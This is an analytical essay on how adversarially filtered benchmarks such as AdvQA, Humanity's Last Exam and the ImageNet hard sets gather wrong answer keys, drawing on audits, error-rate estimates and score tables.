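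The formula also gives all the scores in a dataset the same sign. It uses the same two average skills for every question, and the fitting method allows only positive values of γ, so more skill always means a better chance of a correct answer. The scores are all positive if the skilled people have a higher average skill than the skilled models, and all negative if they have a lower one. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People got it right 45% of the time and models 17%, but its AdvScore is −0.365. Sung and colleagues take such cases as evidence that AdvScore is more reliable than success rates. A simpler explanation is that the models did better on Bamboogle as a whole. AdvScore can therefore compare datasets, but it cannot identify which questions within a dataset people answer better than models.

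### How AdvQA was made and how the four datasets aged

Five expert trivia writers produced 399 questions for AdvQA in a spring 2023 competition. Like the TrickMe writers, they saw a model's guesses and the words that influenced those guesses. The filter models were two retrieval systems, which look up relevant sentences, and two small language models, DistilBERT and T5. An earlier trial with crowdworkers had produced too many unclear questions, such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?"

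An editor then corrected and filtered the questions, and eight teams of three or four trivia experts played them against models. The organisers also removed questions that players called unclear. Only 182 of the 399 questions remained. One of these asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter in BRICS. The correct answer is Vladimir Putin, but GPT-4 answered "Russia".

The checks missed some faults. One question that passed asks for the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, and the recorded answer is "orange". Sung and colleagues admit that the sky has several colours and the question doesn't specify which part. Two-thirds of the people who answered gave that answer, compared with 8% of the models, so a large human advantage does not prove that a question is clear.

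The scores also depend on which people answered. Crowdworkers answered Bamboogle's questions, while both crowdworkers and the trivia teams answered AdvQA's. "Skilled" means above average within each group, so a skilled Bamboogle respondent may know much less than a skilled AdvQA respondent. The paper's sample human answer to Bamboogle's question about who directed the highest-grossing film is "No idea". The trivia players could also pool their knowledge, while each model answered alone. Some of the difference between 0.31 and −0.21 must come from the respondents, and a fair comparison would give all four datasets to the same people.

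Sung and colleagues report 9,347 human responses in total, although they also report 10,391 for Bamboogle alone. They compared these with the answers of ten models and recalculated each dataset's score for every year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they came out. TrickMe scored highest in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. Sung and colleagues suggest that Bamboogle's score fell because its questions rely on a single two-step trick, and that models may have been trained on questions like FM2's.

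AdvQA declined the least, but it is also the newest. Its writers started in 2023. By then, TrickMe had been public for years and could have entered models' training data. The only model in the 2020 calculation was DPR, a retrieval system that AdvQA's writers were trying to fool, so AdvQA's starting score includes an own-vote penalty. The newest models in the calculation are from 2024, and today's much stronger models would probably lower AdvQA's score too.

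The paper's account of what makes a question adversarial is based on few questions. Sung and colleagues found that commonsense knowledge and lifestyle topics contributed most to AdvScore, but only 8 of the questions relied on common sense and 11 were about lifestyle. One such question asks which play is left after subtracting four from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. The group is the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*.

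### Finding wrong keys from the pattern of answers

When an answer key is wrong, better respondents match it less often because more of them know the true answer, so the curve linking skill to success slopes downwards. Sung and colleagues' method cannot fit such a curve because it allows only positive discriminability. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses the downward slope to find wrong keys.

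The audit covers 114 models and about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks. It adds two parameters to the formula, a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the success rate of very weak models, which can match a multiple-choice key by guessing, and the ceiling is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. The audit fits the formula to each item twice, once with the ceiling at 100% and once with it at zero. In the second version, success falls as ability rises. If that version fits the answers better, the audit flags the item as suspect.

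It flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding items where the choice was a matter of taste, 95% had a wrong key. For one question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

A much simpler method did nearly as well. It ranked items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, and 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong keys. The figure was 72.5% for the two-parameter formula, with low discriminability as the sign of a wrong key.

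These percentages depend on which keys GPT-5.4 judged to be wrong after reading arguments from models on both sides. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking. But if strong models make the same mistake, a correct key could look suspect, and GPT-5.4 could then wrongly reject it.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts, shows how the method could go wrong on an adversarial test. The audit assumed that all of the set's answer keys were right, but the method still flagged 6 of 165 items. On these, weak models guessed roughly at random while strong models chose the same tempting wrong option. Writers of adversarial questions try to produce this pattern, so the method would flag some of their best questions along with questions that have wrong keys. Answers from skilled people could help separate the two, since their independent agreement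 with a key is good evidence that it is right.

The method also needs many models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, 98% had wrong answer keys when all 114 models were used, compared with 90% for 29 models and 71% for seven. The ten models in the AdvQA study would probably be too few for a reliable audit.

Wrong answer keys can also reveal that a model has learned a benchmark's answers. On tests of answer quality, one reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong keys the method detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. It may have seen the items in training, or it may have learned the same bad labelling patterns from similar data.

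### When models beat most people

Requiring people to outperform models works well for everyday tasks. Most people can do these tasks, so human performance is easy to check, and a model that fails is doing worse than most people. Knowledge questions are different because models now know more than most people.

In 2025, whether people beat models at quizbowl depended on who was playing. For *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), expert writers produced 243 questions while watching GPT-3.5's guesses. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered fewer than half of the questions correctly until they had seen at least 90% of the clues. Even so, they were more accurate than the lower three-quarters of the human players for most of each question. People were better at judging when they knew the answer. For a question about *Philosophical Investigations*, models confidently answered "Fermat's Little Theorem"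 and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe", while no human guess was so far off. The older TrickMe questions had become easy for models, and GPT-4 could answer 80% of them after seeing 60% of the clues.

A tournament in June 2025 put people and AI systems on the same teams. QANTA, the quizbowl project that organised it, offered writers $5 for each accepted question on "topics that computers struggle on" and gave them an interface with a model in the loop. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,440 decisions by 23 experienced players. For each bonus question, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI systems, and then chose a final one. The people's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 81.7% for the final answers.

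In the same figures, at least one of the two AI systems was right in 77.6% of cases, and at least one AI or the human team was right in 81.2%. The people were therefore right when both AIs were wrong in 3.6% of cases, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The organisers wanted bonus questions that were hard for both people and AI, so a low human score does not mean the writers had failed. But a test that kept only questions that people answer and models miss would have lost nearly all of this material. The AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best.

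Some questions did separate people from AI systems as intended. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a question on rhythms and themes in Clara Schumann's music, for which AI systems confidently answered Liszt or Chopin while people waited for more clues. On another question, about Magritte's paintings, people often answered "apple" midway through, while several AI systems answered "skull".

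By May 2026 Jordan Boyd-Graber, the computer scientist who leads the project, considered computers more accurate than skilled human players. In *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), he cites a recent set of questions on which his system scored 70% and people about 55%. Computers were also catching up on adversarial questions.

A rule that people must outperform models therefore becomes harder to defend as models improve. It rejects sound questions just because models have learned to answer them, and it shifts the test towards whatever models still get wrong, such as wordplay or very recent events. Bamboogle's negative score means only that the models in the study were better than the crowdworkers at combining two facts, not that Bamboogle is a bad test of that skill. People's success rates are of little use for questions that hardly anyone can answer, so *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025)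 had specialists review the questions instead.

People and models also find different things hard, which is a problem for AdvScore because it gives each question a single difficulty. In the TrickMe matches, models did well on the early clues of ordinary questions, which people found hardest, while people gained most from the easy clues at the end. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on everyday quiz questions written by people. In a pilot comparison, people's accuracy fell gradually as the questions became harder, while models' accuracy on their weak topics was about equally low at every level of difficulty. The 30 open-weight models tested had at most 70 billion parameters. The larger ones scored between 41% and 72% and had the most trouble with popular culture and recent topics. A fairer version of AdvScore would need separate difficulties for people and models.

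Quizbowl's organisers have also looked beyond text for clues that give people an advantage over AI. In *QANTA 2026*, TRAILS announced that clues in the June 2026 tournament could include photographs, artworks, maps and scientific diagrams. Gor and colleagues had argued that AI accuracy still lagged on questions that combine text with other media.

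## Humanity's Last Exam: experts write and frontier models reject

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 academic questions first released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Specialists wrote the questions and answers, and the organisers rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Very few people know the answers to questions like this, so to find errors the organisers relied mainly on reviewers who read the questions and on members of the public who reported mistakes. Several groups have since rechecked the answers and all found many errors, but they disagree about how many.

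### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which the two organisations and the contributors published in *Nature* in 2026.

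Each writer submitted a question, an answer and a detailed explanation of the answer. The question needed one short answer that experts would accept and that a quick web search would not find. Writers could use their own unpublished research. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest ask for an exact answer such as a number or a name. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test.

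Each question then went to the filter models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and, if the question had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if all the models got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. If six models each picked one of five options at random, at least one would be right 74% of the time, so a rule that all must fail would reject most such questions. Allowing one correct answer cuts the share rejected to 34%.

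Writers could change a question and try again. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to adjust the question, for instance by changing the number of options. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

The filter models scored above zero on the finished test because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Both scores are lowered by the models' own part in filtering the questions. The organisers warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The questions were also hard for DeepSeek R1, which took no part in the filtering and scored 8.5% on the questions without images.

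### Review without solving

Reviewers with graduate degrees chose submissions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews. The reviewers graded it against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the writer could revise it. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers they had trained approved questions that had done well in the first. The process reduced the 13,000 submissions to about 6,000 candidates, and then to the 2,500 public questions and a private set. The organisers withhold the private set to detect models that have learned the public answers.

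The reviewers mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, the project's original paper, they did not have to verify a writer's solution if that would take more than five minutes. A graduate-level problem often takes much longer, so for many questions the writer was probably the only person who had worked out the answer. By contrast, at least two people besides the writer had confirmed the label of every test item in Adversarial NLI.

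Grading cannot correct a wrong answer key either. A judge model, o3-mini, compares each answer with the key and is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

Before the release, the organisers checked accuracy by recruiting students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. The published paper gives the sample size as 200, the earlier version as 300. The students, organisers and question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers then used the results to look for similar problems in other questions, such as open-ended wording, answers that depended on rounding, and writers with low acceptance rates. They removed or revised many of these questions and then audited a second sample. They estimated from this work that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answer keys. With a sample of 200, the uncertainty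 is about five percentage points either way.

After the release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors and checked each report by hand. They also looked for questions that were too easy to look up, flagging any that a model with web search answered correctly and a model without it did not. They removed the flagged questions that were easy to find online, and the leading models' scores hardly changed. This check misses questions whose answer key contradicts the published answer, because a model that finds the published answer is marked wrong.

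### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, reported a much higher error rate for HLE's chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) describes in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* how its researchers examined the 321 of these questions without images. They used Crow, an agent based on their PaperQA2 software that searches scientific papers and answers with citations, and asked independent experts to assess the questions. Peer-reviewed work supported about half of the answer keys and directly contradicted about 30%. Whether the remaining 20% were correct depended on how one read the question or the evidence.

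FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers were contradicted, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. If that margin is one standard error, the sample was about 150 questions and the 95% range is about 22% to 36%. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*.

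An agent like Crow makes this kind of audit practical because it can search thousands of papers for evidence on an obscure question. But it can only compare an answer key with published work. It may reject a correct key based on a new experiment because older papers contradict it, or accept a key that repeats a common error in the literature. The experts were meant to catch such cases, although they could make the same mistakes.

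### Did the prizes reward mistakes?

FutureHouse attributed the errors to HLE's rule of accepting only questions that leading models failed. A misleading question or a wrong answer key could therefore help a writer as much as a hard question did, as in *Beat the Machine*. A chemist who makes an honest mistake sees every model give a different answer and has reason to think the question is a success. The reviewer sees the same result and isn't required to work through the solution. The prizes and the offer of co-authorship encourage people to submit as many such questions as they can.

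The prizes may not be the main cause of the wrong answer keys, however. Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of wrong answer keys in a test even when nobody is paid. The organisers also chose the prizewinners after review, so beating the models was not enough to win $5,000. Co-authorship was easier to get, since it required only one accepted question. The organisers treated a low acceptance rate as a warning sign, which suggests that some writers did submit many poor questions.

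The organisers replied with their own review, in which several experts examined a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and the question writers could defend their answer keys. It found an error rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when the organisers counted every question to which at least one expert objected. That is close to FutureHouse's 29%, so most of the gap seems to come from how the two groups handled disagreement. The question sets also differed, because the organisers included health.

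The organisers gave three reasons for preferring the lower figure. First, in several cases one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed a key the others had doubted, which is a good argument for using several reviewers. Second, some keys come from the writers' own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily check. But FutureHouse's 29% includes only keys that published work contradicts, not those for which it found no evidence. Third, some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers had looked for an answer that was right regardless of the options. This may explain some of the disputes, but only about a quarter of HLE is multiple-choice.

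Letting authors defend their keys can push the estimate in either direction, because they know the subject best but also want their questions to stay in the test. More importantly, the reply is about how many keys are wrong and says little about why. The organisers could test FutureHouse's explanation by checking the keys of some questions that the filter models answered correctly. If those keys were much more reliable than those in HLE, the filter would be the main cause of the errors. If the two error rates were similar, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of writing specialist questions.

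### Checking and repairing the whole test

FutureHouse covered only about an eighth of HLE. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set out to check all 2,500 questions. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each question, its answer and its explanation were sound. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which showed where their answers strongly disagreed with the answer key. In-house experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions without changes.

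In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the faulty questions without changing what each was meant to test. Models generated further repairs, and in-house experts chose or wrote the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 went into an "uncertain" group, with notes on what kind of specialist might resolve them.

The 1,832 questions outside the first group did not all have wrong keys. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. The second stage also covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Questions from other fields mostly ended up in the uncertain group because the team could not settle them, and reviewers had explicitly rejected very few of those. But among the answers the team corrected in the five fields, between 71% and 97%, depending on the subject,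 were incorrect. The others were incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

In one computer science question, the key was wrong because the writer had been too subtle. The question concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A small draft model proposes the next words, and the larger target model accepts each one with a probability of

min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to the proposed word. The question asked what share of proposals would be accepted if the same model played both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the share is exactly 1. The writer's key was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips calculate the two probabilities in slightly different ways. That can happen on real hardware, but it is not a property of the algorithm. A model that gave the textbook answer lost the point, and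 the question looked hard.

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the questions without images, before and after the repairs:

| Model | All questions: original | All questions: repaired | Faulty questions: original | Faulty questions: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
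| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over five attempts. "Faulty" questions are those whose wording or answer the team changed.*

Most models gained between 7 and 10 points on the whole test and between 30 and 40 on the faulty questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, dividing the first gain by the second gives the faulty questions' share of the test. For GPT-5.2, 9.95 divided by 38.04 is 26%. The result is almost exactly the same for four of the other models, and it is 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So the team changed the wording or the answer of about a quarter of the text questions, well above the organisers' 15.4%. Some of those changes may have been small, but the uncertain group could contain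 further errors.

The faulty questions were also easier than the others once the team had repaired them. Given that a quarter of the questions were repaired, Grok's scores imply that it solved about 24% of the unchanged questions and 43% of the repaired ones. The figures for GPT-5.2 were about 40% and 52%, and for Gemini they differed by only about one point. This is what label-error enrichment would produce. Many of these questions had passed the filter because of a fault and were not especially hard.

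The repaired questions may also look easier because the new keys lean towards answers that models give. The models' answers helped the team decide which keys to examine, and models proposed some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk without removing it. There is little sign that the team favoured its own company's model, Qwen3-Max, which gained about as much as its competitors. A stronger test would have experts repair a sample of questions without seeing any model's answers.

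The repairs changed the scores much more than the ranking. The seven models stayed in the same order, apart from a tie that the new scores broke. But the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from seven points to five, and the gap between Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 from five to two.

The repairs also affected measurements of calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Models taking HLE must state their confidence in each answer. The organisers reported large calibration errors and concluded that models were often confident when they were wrong. On the faulty questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the repairs. Some of the apparent overconfidence had come from models confidently giving correct answers when the answer key was wrong.

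### Physicists recheck the failures

By September 2026 the best models were strong enough that their failures could point to errors in the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined six physics benchmarks, including 202 text-only physics questions from HLE. The auditors were physicists, mostly at Yale.

To save the experts' time, the team looked only at the 98 HLE questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. A physicist who knew the subfield first decided whether the question was well posed and the answer key correct. If so, the physicist checked whether the model's answer was also correct, perhaps in a different mathematical form. The model had made a real mistake on only 8 of the 98 questions. On another 4, the judge model had rejected a correct answer. The remaining 86 had a faulty question or answer key.

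The team used the same procedure for three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams. For two expert-written benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, it checked questions whether or not the model had failed them.

| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Marking error | Model error | Faulty share of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | at least 43% of 202 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | at least 13% of 100 |
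| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | at least 26% of 100 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | at least 18% of 100 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 38% of 56 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 60% of 50 |

*Counts from Ansari and colleagues. The last column divides the first by the number of questions that the team tested or, for CritPt, checked.*

Across all six benchmarks, faulty questions and keys caused 194 of the 308 apparent errors, or 63%. This does not mean that 63% of all the questions were faulty, because wrong keys are more common among the questions that a strong model fails.

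The last column is more useful for judging FutureHouse's explanation. HLE's physics questions have a higher fault rate than those in the three benchmarks based on existing exercises, which fits the idea that the filter and the incentives did harm. But the rates are also high for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which both consist of advanced questions that experts wrote from scratch. Difficulty and a lack of checking could therefore explain much of HLE's problem.

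The physicists' 43% is also far above the organisers' 15.4% for HLE as a whole. Physics questions may be faulty more often than those in other subjects. In HLE-Verified, reviewers judged the wording valid in only 30% of the physics questions that had failed the first stage, compared with over 92% in mathematics. The physicists also counted a question as faulty if it left out an assumption needed to find the intended answer. They had a strong model's solution to compare with the answer key, while the organisers' students had to find errors by solving questions from a random sample.

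After the team removed 86 faulty questions from the 202 in HLE physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Nearly all of this increase comes from the removal itself, since 47.3% of 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116. The higher score is therefore only as reliable as the physicists' judgement that the 86 questions were faulty.

The method also favours GPT-5.6-Sol, because the team checked only the questions that this model had failed. If its answer had matched a wrong key, the question stayed in and the model kept the point. A question with a wrong key would also have stayed in if only Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost a point on it. This bias is the reverse of an own-vote penalty, and the results fit it, with gains of 31 points for GPT-5.6-Sol, 29 for Claude Fable 5 and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence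 that the models were underrated, because the physicists repaired 29 of its questions and removed only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

The filter was meant to find questions that expose real weaknesses, and some of HLE's physics questions do. One asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of several vacuum diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead. In a question about an exploding projectile, it applied a centre-of-mass rule to the fragments' landing points, although the fragments could land at different times.

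### Wrong keys and the top of the scale

HLE scores have risen quickly. Every model in the organisers' first tests scored below 9%. GPT-5 later scored 25.3%, and by January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page, at 61.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1%.

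These scores are closer to the achievable maximum than they look. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong and a perfect model never matches them, it will score 84.6%. If 26% of the questions are faulty and a perfect model still gets credit for a fifth of those, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, it will score about 79%. On these assumptions, Claude Opus 5.5 answers between 73% and 76% of the sound questions correctly.

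Wrong answer keys also account for a growing share of the errors as models improve. They would explain about a sixth to a fifth of the failures for a model that scored 5% in early 2025, and between 40% and 54% for one that scores 61.4%. They also shrink the differences between leading models' scores. A model that leads another by four points on the sound questions will lead by only about three points on the whole test.

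The organisers expect models to reach this "noise ceiling" and plan to offer an updated version, HLE-Rolling, with corrections and new questions. Until researchers move to a corrected version, a very high score on the original should raise suspicion. A model that scored 95% would have to match many of the wrong answers in the key, because it made the same mistakes as the question writers or had learned the published answers.

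## ImageNet hard sets: how keeping failures collects wrong labels

The audits of Humanity's Last Exam did not settle whether its filter had collected wrong answer keys or whether specialist questions are just hard to write correct keys for. Answering this requires a dataset in which people have checked every label, including those of items a filter discards. People have twice relabelled the entire validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The set has 50,000 images, each labelled with one of 1,000 class names such as "pier" or "barbershop". In November 2026 Guo, a researcher at Meta, ran hundreds of filters on these images and counted the wrong labels among the images each filter kept.

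### Relabelled images and 103 classifiers

The main source of correct labels is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues made from scratch and describe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice at once. They worked through related classes in groups and looked up species they did not know. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, and a search traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects from several classes. Guo excluded the 2% of images on which the annotators were unsure and found that 11.1% of the remaining labels were wrong.

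In an earlier relabelling, ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes that models proposed. According to ReaL, 15.7% of the labels are wrong. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images, so Guo reports the main results under both. The figures below use ReImageNet unless noted otherwise.

The filter models came from 103 public image classifiers. Sixty-seven were trained on ImageNet's labels, 22 were image–text models such as CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and 14 were trained on much larger collections and then adapted to ImageNet. A filter kept an image when its models' answers differed from the original label. Guo made the filters stricter by requiring more models to fail, or each model to fail on several crops of the same image.

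### From 11% wrong labels to 61%

The strictest filter kept only the images that 66 classifiers from the first group all got wrong. There were 1,892 of them, or 3.8% of the set, and 61% of those with a settled label were mislabelled. The rise from 11.1% to 61% is label-error enrichment, and a short formula describes it:

θ = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, and θ is the share among the images the filter keeps. The filter keeps a share f of all images and a share c of the wrongly labelled ones. From a pool of N images, it therefore keeps fN images, of which cπN have wrong labels, so θ = cπ/f.

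Solving for c, the share of wrongly labelled images that the filter kept, gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%. A wrongly labelled image was therefore about 12 times as likely to stay in. The filter still dropped most of the wrongly labelled images, because at least one of the 66 classifiers usually gave the wrong label that ImageNet had recorded.

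Another 26% of the images had a correct label but showed several objects, so a model could be marked wrong for naming another one. Only 11%, or 204 images, were what a hard test needs, because each showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers could name.

Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label, a common way to look for labelling errors. Among the same number of images with the lowest confidence, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were images the strict filter had also selected. A strict filter and an error detector therefore select much the same images, although a benchmark maker keeps them and someone cleaning a dataset corrects or removes them.

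Both relabellings relied on suggestions from models. Volkov and colleagues concede that such suggestions may nudge annotators, which could pull the corrected labels towards the classifiers' answers and inflate the 61%. Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Its corrected labels come from about 50 human votes per image. Only 0.8% of the original labels were wrong, but the strictest filters kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels.

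### The curve and its misses

A filter made of one standard classifier, ResNet-50, kept about a quarter of the ImageNet images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. As filters became stricter, the share of wrong labels rose along roughly one curve. Each time the number of images kept halved, that share grew by a factor of 1.34 if the filter had added models and 1.49 if it had added crops. At a factor of 1.34, halving the number of images kept removes only a third of the wrongly labelled ones.

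For filters that add models, the fitted curve is approximately

θ = π × 1.48 × f^(−0.42)

If such a filter keeps 10.8% of ImageNet, the formula gives wrong labels for about 42% of the kept images. The formula is a fit and isn't accurate for every filter. For a filter that keeps every image, it gives 16%, but the true figure is 11.1%.

Guo fitted the curve on the first group of classifiers and tested it on 394 filters built from the other two groups. The curve's predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for each group. Two simple assumptions, that filtering changes nothing and that every wrongly labelled image stays in, were each off by at least 29 points for one group and 39 for the other. This is strong evidence that the curve doesn't depend on one kind of classifier, but all the filters ran on the same 50,000 images.

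Rerunning the filters behind three published benchmarks on ImageNet, and three new filters on ImageNet-V2, gave mixed results:

| Images and filter | Images kept | Wrong labels: measured | Wrong labels: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, filter of ImageNet-D | 10.8 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet, filter of ImageNet-Hard | 3.3 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| ImageNet, filter of ImageNet-A, 200 classes | 2.3 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
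| The same filter with all 1,000 classes | 6.9 | 28.1 | 32 |
| ImageNet-V2, one ResNet-50 fails | 36.8 | 27.1 | 26.5 |
| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 models fail | 20.6 | 42.8 | 33.5 |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 models fail | 7.3 | 66.7 | 45.7 |

*Per cent, from Guo. The ImageNet-A rows cover the 10,000 ImageNet images in that benchmark's 200 classes.*

On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 images collected by the same method as the original ImageNet, the curve was accurate for the mildest filter but far too low for the strictest. This result depends on who checks the labels. When two judge models checked them instead of people, 53% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed had a wrong label, below the 58% that the curve then predicted.

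On CIFAR-10 the predictions were off by 10.1 points on average, and the strictest filters again collected more wrong labels than expected. Guo traced this to the classifiers' accuracy. A single CIFAR-10 filter keeps about half of the wrongly labelled images, like an ImageNet filter, but very few of the correctly labelled ones, because the best classifier gets only 0.8% of the test images wrong. The same effect appears within ImageNet, where wrong labels account for 18% of the apparent mistakes of AlexNet, the weakest of the 66 classifiers, and 42% of those of the strongest. A test filtered with today's best models should therefore contain more wrong labels than older benchmarks did.

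### ImageNet-D and ImageNet-Hard

Rerunning a published filter on ImageNet measures what the filter does, but the benchmark itself used other images, and people cleaned it afterwards.

For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to draw objects in odd settings or materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. Each image is labelled with the object named in the instruction, so the label is wrong whenever the generator failed to draw that object. CLIP recognised about 94% of the pool. They kept images that four classifiers all misclassified, three of them versions of CLIP, and graduate students then removed unsuitable ones. A further check by 679 crowdworkers found 91% agreement. Guo's 41% applies to the filter without these human checks. The finished set has 4,835 images, and its error rate is unknown.

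*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) used a stricter filter. The team took images from ImageNet and several related sets and kept those that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. They removed 295 hopeless cases, such as an entirely black image labelled "great white shark". One author then checked the remaining 13,630 images and flagged 3,133 as doubtful. Students reviewed those, and the team removed 2,280. They also dropped 370 images from overlapping classes, such as "tub" and "bathtub". The team estimated that 14.7% of the remaining 10,980 images still had wrong labels.

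Guo found many more wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard. About half of the benchmark comes from the ImageNet validation set, so ReImageNet's labels apply to it directly. In that half, 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers. With the filter alone, 54% of the images that pass have wrong labels, so the cleaning probably helped a good deal, but the remaining error rate was still nearly three times ImageNet's own. One weakness of the cleaning was that the students reviewed only the images that a single author had flagged.

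For the other half, a volunteer labelled 200 images without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 143 of them and judged 41% of those labels wrong. The true figure may be higher, because the same person missed 4 of 14 errors in control images with known labels. But some of the labels judged wrong come from ObjectNet, whose photographers already knew what each object was, so these labels may be correct even if nobody can recognise the object from the picture.

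### ImageNet-A: selection by hand

ImageNet-A is the main exception. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) restricted it to 200 classes that would be glaring mistakes to confuse, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded images from sites including Flickr and the wildlife site iNaturalist, and showed ten crops of each to two ResNet-50 classifiers. They discarded an image if either classifier was right on any crop or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A program then limited how often the same confusion could appear.

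Graduate students who had memorised the classes chose the final ImageNet-A images by hand, looking for clear pictures of a single class. For dragonflies, the filter cut 81,413 downloaded images to 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions cut those to 1,452. The students picked 80 of these, about one in eighteen. For ImageNet-Hard, by contrast, people removed images that looked wrong and kept the rest.

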